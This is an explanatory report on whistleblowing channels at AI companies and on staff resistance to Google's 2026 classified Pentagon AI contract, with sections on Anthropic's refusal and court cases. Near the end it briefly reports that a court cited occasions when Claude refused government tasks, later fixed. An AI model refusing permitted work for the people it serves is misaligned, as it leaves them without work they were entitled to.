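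Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to allow open challenge of risk decisions and to keep channels for reporting concerns (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Their guide, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Signatories also promise to remind workers every year of their whistleblower policy and to make it readily available, "such as by publishing it on their website". A company could arguably meet that requirement by posting the policy on an internal site. The only visible test of Google's process so far, Andreas Kirsch's formal disclosure about his contract, is discouraging.

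Microsoft's assurance of anonymous reporting has had less independent comment than its competitors' systems, because AIWI's comparison of six companies leaves Microsoft out.

xAI gave a reason for secrecy. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), its answer was that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also covers only people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it has done OpenAI no obvious harm. A published policy also lets job applicants compare employers before they sign. Meta declined to sign the European code, which means that it has to show the EU by other means that it meets its safety duties.

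### Five tests of a channel

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes what a good law would require of a company's internal reporting channel. Together with AIWI's reviews, it suggests five tests for such a channel.

An internal reporting channel should be independent of the people accused. Ganz and Koch want it to be independent of both executives and the legal team, ideally under the board's control, with an option to report straight to the board. Company lawyers are a problem because they represent the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group quoted by AIWI, advises insiders to be wary of any channel that the legal department handles, since its lawyers have no duty to pass complaints to the government.

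An anonymous reporting channel should let the investigator question the reporter without learning who she is. Otherwise the investigator cannot follow up on a vague report, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate one.

Deadlines keep people who report a concern from waiting indefinitely. Ganz and Koch argue that without deadlines, people tend to assume nobody will act, which they call the main deterrent to reporting. Their benchmark for government agencies is the EU's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

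An appeal lets a person other than the first investigator review the concern again. It would matter most for someone in Maria's position, who has specific grounds to doubt the first answer.

Published statistics let staff see whether reports lead to action. AIWI wants companies to track how many reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were. A company could publish these figures without revealing anything about its models.

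The table applies the tests to the companies' public commitments. "Unknown" means the company has not published enough for outsiders to judge, and its actual practice may be better or worse.

| Company | Independence | Anonymity | Deadlines | Appeal | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial: checks for conflicts in misconduct cases, but the Compliance team's own independence is unclear | Pass | Partial: fixed for misconduct, none for AI safety concerns | Fail | Fail |
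| Anthropic | Partial: a choice of recipients, and a director if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer | Pass | Partial: "promptly", with no number of days | None in the scaling policy | Fail, apart from informal information given during a review with METR |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Promised | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |
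| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |

The last column reflects AIWI's view in December 2025 that no AI company had published regular figures on its channel. Anthropic had come closest, by promising to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally.

OpenAI's partial marks are an improvement on its 2024 policy. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations on that policy and judged that the new version wholly or partly met eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the comments arrived. AIWI still found no promise of the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, of quarterly reports to officers and directors, or of a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. A company can comply with the Act without writing these into its policy,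 but employees who read the policy won't know what they are owed. In AIWI's favourable reading, OpenAI opens the anonymous channel to everyone, while the Act covers only a narrow class of employees.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) also credits OpenAI with a public policy that covers violations, reporting, investigation and confidentiality. Ratings like this assess documents, so they can't show whether an investigator at OpenAI would stand up to an executive trying to meet a launch date.

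A good policy doesn't guarantee legal protection either. AIWI notes that a company's promises usually don't create enforceable rights for at-will employees unless a statute backs them. It cites research by whistleblowing lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The comparable figure for cases documented by the SEC is 95%.

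Those percentages make internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people report internally first. If 75% of whistleblowers start inside, we would expect them to suffer about 75% of the retaliation even if reporting inside carried no extra risk. If they suffered 95% of it, retaliation would be about six times as common among them as among those who first reported outside. This is a rough estimate, since one figure counts successful cases and the other counts documented retaliation. Part of the difference also arises because an employer can't easily punish someone for going to the SEC if it doesn't know she went.

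### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

There are too few public cases at AI companies to show what usually follows a report, so researchers look to other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies a random sample of 30 cases since 1970, drawn from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

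Each case took between 90 minutes and three hours to code. Interviews, press reports and academic work were used to fill in 58 fields on the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the steps of the disclosure, any retaliation and the person's motives. Fields were left blank when the evidence was thin, so results are given as ranges. For example, between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57–67%) suffered retaliation.

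Half of the famous whistleblowers in the sample made their first report inside the organisation and half outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. These figures show that people who became well known had seldom got a satisfactory response inside, but they can't show whether internal channels usually fail. An engineer whose company listens to her and quietly fixes the fault doesn't become a famous whistleblower, so the successes of internal reporting are missing from the data almost by definition.

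At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, while 27% had a financial motive. Only four people in the sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker don't conclude that money is unimportant. They rely instead on a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, and on the record of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. They suggest a higher percentage for AI whistleblowers, who may give up very lucrative careers in a small industry where everyone knows everyone.

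A reward set as a percentage of the penalty only helps if the penalty is large. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be worth at most $300,000 per violation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so a reward of that size would replace only about half a year's income. Beri and Baker therefore also recommend penalties high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

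Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, later lost it. Beri and Baker find the low number surprising and think the sample explains much of it, because cases with a named person make better news stories and so become better known. They also suspect that distress affected people's judgement. Some may have gone public deliberately, to make any retaliation easier to see. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, but they base this more on the retaliation they found and on common sense than on the four cases.

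Their evidence for offering advice is weaker still. They had the general impression that many of the whistleblowers were under severe stress, and they cite a separate study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers had stress-related health problems. From this they argue that a government whistleblower office should help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. Such help would be useful in AI because it is often unclear whether a model counts as dangerous before anyone has used it, and SB 53 makes protection depend on reasonable cause. Anthropic's route for informal questions offers a limited version of this inside the company, where it can help people interpret the scaling policy but can't give them independent legal advice.

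Beri and Baker acknowledge their study's limits. The sample includes only people whose disclosures succeeded, so it can't show how they differ from people who were ignored or kept quiet. It favours famous cases, and 73% of the cases occurred in the United States. The sample is also small enough that, even if its 30 cases had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, the 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate between roughly 40% and 75%. And 43% of the cases concerned government bodies, where staff often have statutory protection or face criminal secrecy laws, conditions unlike those of a researcher at a private AI company.

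The finding about what discouraged people from reporting probably carries over best to AI companies. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. A company can reduce both, for example by publishing how many reports led to a change.

### The case for keeping disputes inside

Security, trade secrets and partial information give the companies reasons to want to hear concerns first and to limit what is disclosed outside.

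Security is the most obvious reason to restrict information about safety concerns. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapons question, or of how testers got around its safeguards, could help someone do the same. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes mishandling restricted data and leaking to the media. Anthropic said it was showing its full risk reports to fewer people because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company has grown. California's legislature largely accepted this reasoning in SB 53, which lets companies redact their published safety documents to protect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or trade secrets. The law also exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests, on the ground that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

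Trade secrets matter because a few sentences about a training method can be worth a great deal to a rival. A company that can't trust its staff with such information will share it with fewer of them, which would leave fewer people able to notice a danger.

One argument for raising a concern internally is that the objector often has only part of the relevant information. OpenAI describes judging safety concerns as "a high context endeavor" and asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, on sound reasoning and after real debate. This can be a fair point, as Maria's case shows. If the test really was misconfigured, she would have spread a false alarm by going to a newspaper, and an internal investigator could have told her about the error in a day.

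When people inside a company have only partial information, the company is at least partly responsible. The more tightly it restricts who can see what, the fewer people can check a claim that a problem is under control. Directors may see only what executives choose to show them, and the employee raising the concern may have the information they lack.

Security and trade secrets are good reasons to keep a dispute out of the press, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a regulator who must treat the report as confidential. OpenAI concedes this by letting its staff report to a government authority without telling the company first. The argument from partial information does apply to regulators, because an agency with few AI experts could misread a test log as easily as a journalist. Ganz and Koch propose giving the agencies that expertise.

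Independent evaluators fall between the two. Anthropic promises to show every part of its risk reports to outside reviewers, who must keep its secrets but may publish their disagreements and any concerns about how the company behaved during the review. They could judge Maria's test without making it public. But the company chooses the reviewers and decides what they receive. Employees have no comparable permission to tell an evaluator anything more, and one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said he lost his job over this kind of contact.

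## How Google staff opposed its classified Pentagon contract

Internal reporting channels are of little use to staff who object to a lawful contract, because there is no misconduct to investigate. Google staff who opposed the company's military work have instead relied on petitions, private lobbying and resignations. In 2018 they persuaded Google to give up a Pentagon contract. In 2026 they tried to stop a deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks, but Google signed it.

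### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and analyse objects in drone footage, partly to help the military choose targets. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed an internal petition against the company's work on it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google's leaders resisted the protest at first, then let the contract expire in March 2019. The software company Palantir took over the work.

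The protest also led Google to publish AI principles in 2018, with a section on applications it would not pursue. These included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The pledge did not rule out military customers, so Google could still sell the Pentagon services for other uses. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

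DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, had gone further. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human deciding each strike. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it personally.

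### How the pledge disappeared

On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, sent a letter urging Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME obtained a copy and reported on it that August, and GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* gives the date and the share of staff. The signatories believed the contracts broke Google's own AI rules. They objected mainly to Google's cloud business, which sold services, including AI developed at DeepMind, to governments and militaries. They did not name a specific war, but linked to reports that the Israeli military was using AI for surveillance and targeting. They asked for a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology and for a new governance body. Google had taken no decisive action by the time the letter became public, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military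 and defense contracts*.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance prohibitions from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. The revised principles still call for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights, but they replace the bans with a judgement about whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

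Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google would reach the same decisions case by case. But the change made it much harder for staff to object. Employees could no longer point to a weapons contract as a broken promise. Instead, they had to persuade their managers that the company had misjudged the costs and benefits, probably without having seen everything the managers had considered.

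Military sales grew quickly after that. In July 2025 Google announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's AI office (Kelly, 2025). That December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for all its personnel, using Google's Gemini models. By March 2026 Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI agents for tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. All of this work was unclassified, and classified work came next.

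### What "any lawful use" means

An "any lawful use" term lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. AI companies normally attach a usage policy that forbids some lawful uses as well as unlawful ones, and they can cut off a customer who breaks it. Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier gives up the power to block lawful uses.

The difference matters most where the law is permissive. Suppose an intelligence analyst buys records from a commercial data broker and asks Gemini to work out where thousands of Americans have been and whom they met. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say American law currently allows agencies to buy such data and feed it to AI systems. A ban on mass surveillance would let the supplier refuse this use, whereas the "any lawful use" term would not.

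The Pentagon argued that commercial companies should not dictate how the armed forces use a product in wartime or while preparing for war. The argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Google's board, and because a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. Critics reply that the relevant laws predate modern AI, and that the government is the first to judge whether its own conduct is lawful.

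On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept such terms. In February it threatened Anthropic, which wanted to keep contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, while Google was still negotiating.

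### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, one of the critics of OpenAI's White House commitments mentioned earlier, was then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, is the fullest account of an attempt from inside the company to stop the deal. Turner says he never quotes private words without permission and describes private conversations only briefly. He warns, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." The description of his private exchanges below relies only on his account.

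Turner's campaign began with a different contract. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner doubted that even a hundred resignations by research engineers would change its position, but he thought a few people it could hardly replace might persuade it. The obvious candidate was Dean, who had joined as Google's 30th employee, helped lead the Gemini project and publicly condemned the shootings.

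Turner wrote to Dean on 9 February. Dean suggested emailing Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, along with Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed them, asking Google to stop working with the immigration enforcement agency and the wider department. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch a few weeks later.

Turner learned of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic on 25 February, at a conference in Paris held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, for a public statement. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, and the organisers promised to poll members on whether to support Anthropic. Turner says the poll never took place and the association made no statement.

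The next day he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner understood that Google disliked staff organising openly in large channels, so he privately approached the people who had reacted. Within a day or two he and a few friends had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the same red lines. The petition sought protection from surveillance only for Americans, which Turner later regretted because it conceded too much before negotiations had begun.

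In March, Dean and 17 others from DeepMind signed an amicus brief, a court submission by outsiders with an interest in a case, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had prompted eight of the 18 to sign. This part of the campaign has the best outside evidence of an effect. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' worries that the company might back out of military work again, as it had in 2018. Turner also sent memos urging Google's lawyers to file their own brief. They didn't, although Microsoft filed one.

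Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google wouldn't accept an "any lawful use" deal. He responded with a memo arguing that it probably would, citing its government contracts, its exposure to antitrust action and its record of complying when less was at stake. Google did accept such a deal, but Turner says he had persuaded none of the managers that it would.

### The 25-page proposal

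Turner expected Pichai to ask any objector what they wanted instead, so during his holidays he wrote a 25-page framework of contract language and oversight rules. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on it. The framework would have barred AI targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. It also provided for audits that respected military secrecy.

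Because a ban is worth little if nobody enforces it, much of the design concerned who would do so:

- Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on government contracts. Google Cloud would hold two of its seven seats, and members would step aside from their own deals.
- A review could delay a contract by no more than 10 days.
- The body would give its advice privately to the chief scientist and Pichai. If they overrode it, a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had done so.
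- Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings that the rules had been broken.

Turner added some provisions that he was prepared to bargain away, such as letting the body appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The plan's weak point was that everything else depended on the chief scientist. Turner chose that post because Dean held it, but Dean left Google in August and Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet. Control of the body might therefore have passed within months to an executive who had helped remove the weapons pledge.

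Turner brought the framework to his lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean "didn't take up the idea", and Turner won't discuss the rest of the conversation. After a week of trying to go through managers, Turner wrote directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework.

It got no further than those two, who didn't answer at first. After a reminder, one of them sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but told him he wouldn't hear back for months. He returned to the senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline fell in July, and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should see the framework again. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they never replied.

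Turner had avoided the press throughout. He had persisted, reached the chief scientist and DeepMind's chief executive, and brought a concrete alternative, so it is hard to blame the outcome on the wrong choice of channel. Turner allows that the silence may have had a legitimate cause he didn't know about. For example, Google may have been negotiating terms it couldn't discuss with him, or the policy staff may have thought the Pentagon would reject the framework outright.

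Turner is harder on Dean. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding limits in the final contract. This inference is shaky because Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework. Google might therefore have signed the same terms even if Dean had threatened to leave and Pichai had taken the threat seriously.

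### The letter and the signing

On Monday 27 April hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military AI work. When Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared that day, the letter had more than 580 signatures, including over 20 from directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The count soon passed 600, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). The Next Web reported that about a third of the signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

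They asked Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google couldn't see what anyone asked Gemini or what the military did with the answers. Harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The demand was stricter than Turner's, since it would also have excluded classified uses that many signatories might have accepted. It was also simpler, because staff would not have needed an auditor to know whether Google had complied. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit.

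Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Executives probably gave the letter little consideration in the few hours before signing. Turner heard of the deal at 11:45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal, and says Google never announced it internally.

Google has not published the contract. The known wording comes from the news site The Information, as reported in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making",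 and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer and co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, reads "should not be used for" as a statement of preference that the government could ignore without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, says "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike after a target is identified and before the order to fire. Bullock told Nolan that Google would have to remove a filter or other technical safeguard if it blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He considered the terms weaker than OpenAI's, but noted that OpenAI had made less of its contract public.

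Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* quotes Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider as saying the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. She added that Google remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to an answer staff received was a memo that didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

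The company also said it was providing access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. According to Turner, managers had offered staff the same reassurance, which he thinks is misleading. Requests to an ordinary API pass through the supplier's own computers, where the supplier can check them. Turner guesses that for classified work Google installs servers inside the military's network, which would let it accurately describe the arrangement as API access while seeing none of the requests.

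Google still refuses some military projects. On the day it signed the contract, Bloomberg revealed that the company had quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Turner accepts that this review "has teeth". But reviewers can reject a drone swarm project because they know what it is for, whereas under an "any lawful use" contract they have to approve the sale before they know what the customer will do with the model.

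### Who left, and why

The number of signatures kept growing after the deal and reached about a thousand, according to the DeepMind researcher. DeepMind's British staff began a union campaign in May (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Over the next six months, at least four people resigned and publicly linked their decision to Google's military work.

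Turner left on 9 June without another job. He had already been wondering whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, but he thinks he would have stayed a few months longer if Google hadn't signed.

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, announced his resignation the same month. He wrote that Google's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026). In the farewell letter quoted by Paul, he objected to an "any lawful purpose" deal with a government that he believed had repeatedly broken international law. He also accused Google of quietly abandoning its carbon neutrality goal because of the energy its AI models use.

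Nothing Dean or Google has said suggests that his departure on 5 August was a third protest resignation. He left to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. His farewell message, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google's 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years*, is warm and doesn't mention the Pentagon. Pichai and Hassabis announced his exit in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* as part of a wider change of leadership. Pichai wrote that Dean "wants to try something new" and that Google would be a founding investor in the new company. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring Dean's 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it to the contract. Google's investment makes it unlikely that Dean left in protest, though he may have had private reasons as well.

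Dean was an uncertain ally for dissenters. Several years earlier he had raised concerns about a paper by Google's ethical AI team on the risks of large language models, and the company then forced out the team's two leaders. NDTV Profit's *Googlers Contend With Exit Of AI Pioneer And 'Most Google Person'* describes both that dispute and his support for Anthropic.

The morning after the signing, Andreas Kirsch wrote on X that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at DeepMind, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). He stayed for another five months, made his formal disclosure about DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism in that time, and resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for using AI safely in military and classified settings.

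Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped work the day after the deal, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day was 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She didn't want to help make it "easier to escalate the brutality of war".

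The Pentagon contract was only part of her objection, so a stricter one might not have persuaded her to stay. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall, and that racing to deploy AI agents under present conditions was "a terrible idea". In April, while she still hoped to change the outcome, she told Bloomberg that managers mostly responded to workers' concerns by asking them to trust leadership to sign good contracts.

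Google responded to the October resignations by saying it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts, including checks against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave but gave no total, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Why 2018 succeeded and 2026 failed

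The 2024 letter is useful for comparing the two campaigns because it failed before some of the events that people blame for the 2026 defeat.

| | 2018 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff wanted | An end to Project Maven | An end to military contracts | Refusal of all classified work |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Nearly 200, all at DeepMind | Over 600 on the day, later about 1,000 |
| Google's published position | No weapons pledge until after the protest | Weapons and surveillance pledge in force | Pledge removed |
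| What refusal might cost | A contract worth a few million dollars | Existing cloud business | Punishment like Anthropic's |
| Result | Google let the contract expire | No decisive action | Google signed |

The simplest explanation is that too few people signed. Google now has over 190,000 employees, so even 1,000 signatures represent about 0.5% of them, whereas the 4,000 collected in 2018 would still be about 2%. The 2026 signatories included more than 20 senior managers, but their support doesn't seem to have made up for the smaller total. The small number also needs explaining, since the stakes were arguably higher than in 2018.

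A weaker labour market is one possible reason. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven (and is not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), told the magazine that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced workers' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. This fits ordinary software engineers, who might now struggle to find equally good jobs, but it fits leading AI researchers badly. In June two of Google's best-known scientists, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic. People like them could have threatened to leave over the contract, but few seem to have done so.

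Turner gives a reason why even senior staff might hold back. If several of them agree to resign together, the company can offer a few of them large retention bonuses, and the others, unsure who is still committed, give up. As Hirschman would have predicted, the internal protest may also have been weaker because researchers who disliked the deal could easily move to Anthropic instead of fighting it.

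Secrecy made organising harder. Laura Nolan says Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, and the DeepMind researcher said in May that some colleagues still hadn't heard of the letter. But enough people knew to protest in time, because the talks had been in the news since February, when between 800 and 900 Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Secrecy probably matters more from now on, because staff may never learn what the Pentagon does with Gemini, whereas in 2018 they could object to a particular use of their work on drone footage.

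The views of Google's leaders had also changed. In 2018 the company had no published policy on military AI, and its executives wrote one under pressure. By 2026 they had spent years rebuilding the defence business and had publicly removed the policy that restricted it. This change helps explain why the 2024 letter failed even though the policy was then in force and nobody was threatening AI suppliers. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 letter had few signatories and challenged existing contracts.

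Rivals' contracts are often cited too. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to put AI on classified networks. Google could argue that refusing would change little, but it could have made the same argument in 2018, when Palantir was ready to take over Maven.

Unlike in 2018, Google had seen another company punished for refusing. The contract itself was small for Google. Reuters put such deals at up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK. But Anthropic's case had just shown that a supplier that held out could lose far more than one contract, and Google had a large government cloud business and antitrust cases to worry about. The risk of similar punishment best explains why Google turned down the drone contest in February but signed in April, since the Pentagon doesn't appear to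 have threatened anyone for leaving the contest.

Even under the same threat, OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its Pentagon deal after staff and customers protested. Google's contract attracted much less public anger, and the DeepMind researcher suspected the company was hoping people had moved on. Turner believes that if Google had joined Anthropic in refusing, other companies would have found the courage to do the same. He now trusts binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation more than executives' good intentions.

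## Military contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

Two months before Google signed its classified contract, Anthropic refused similar terms and the government punished the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon a day after Anthropic's refusal, so its staff had almost no time to object beforehand. Microsoft staff were protesting against work that their company had been doing for the Israeli military for years.

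### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was willing to do military work. Its model, Claude, was the first from a frontier AI company to run on the American government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued to obtain the contract documents, which *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

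Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the company's refusal on 26 February 2026. He would not accept an "any lawful use" term because it would allow two uses:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can turn the personal data that agencies lawfully buy into a picture of anyone's life. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work.
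- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Amodei thought that current models were too unreliable for this, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and it had not accepted.

These limits would not have satisfied an engineer who objected to war or to helping with air strikes. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

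The Pentagon describes the restrictions as much broader than Amodei does. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The two accounts may not contradict each other, since Michael was talking about terms of service and Amodei about exceptions to a negotiated contract, but they leave unclear how much military work Anthropic was refusing in practice.

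### The designation and the court cases

Before the refusal, the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

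On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the designation. The government normally reserves it for firms tied to foreign adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. *A statement from Dario Amodei*, published the next day, argued that the designation covered only customers who used Claude directly in work on Pentagon contracts.

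Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two different statutes, and the results were opposite. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company. She found that the Pentagon had acted on "a desire to make a public example" of it and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling rests partly on the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private employers, so it does not protect an engineer whose company fires her for speaking out.

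On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

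The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract by refusing, and a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. But relations with the White House improved after Amodei visited in April, according to The Indian Express' *Blacklisted AI company Anthropic, White House ease tensions ahead of IPO*, and the company went public in November at a valuation of well over $1 trillion. Executives at other companies could not have known in February that Anthropic would do so well. The appeals court's reasoning also gives them a new reason to be cautious, because every frontier AI company trains its own models and could push updates to them.

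### "We Will Not Be Divided"

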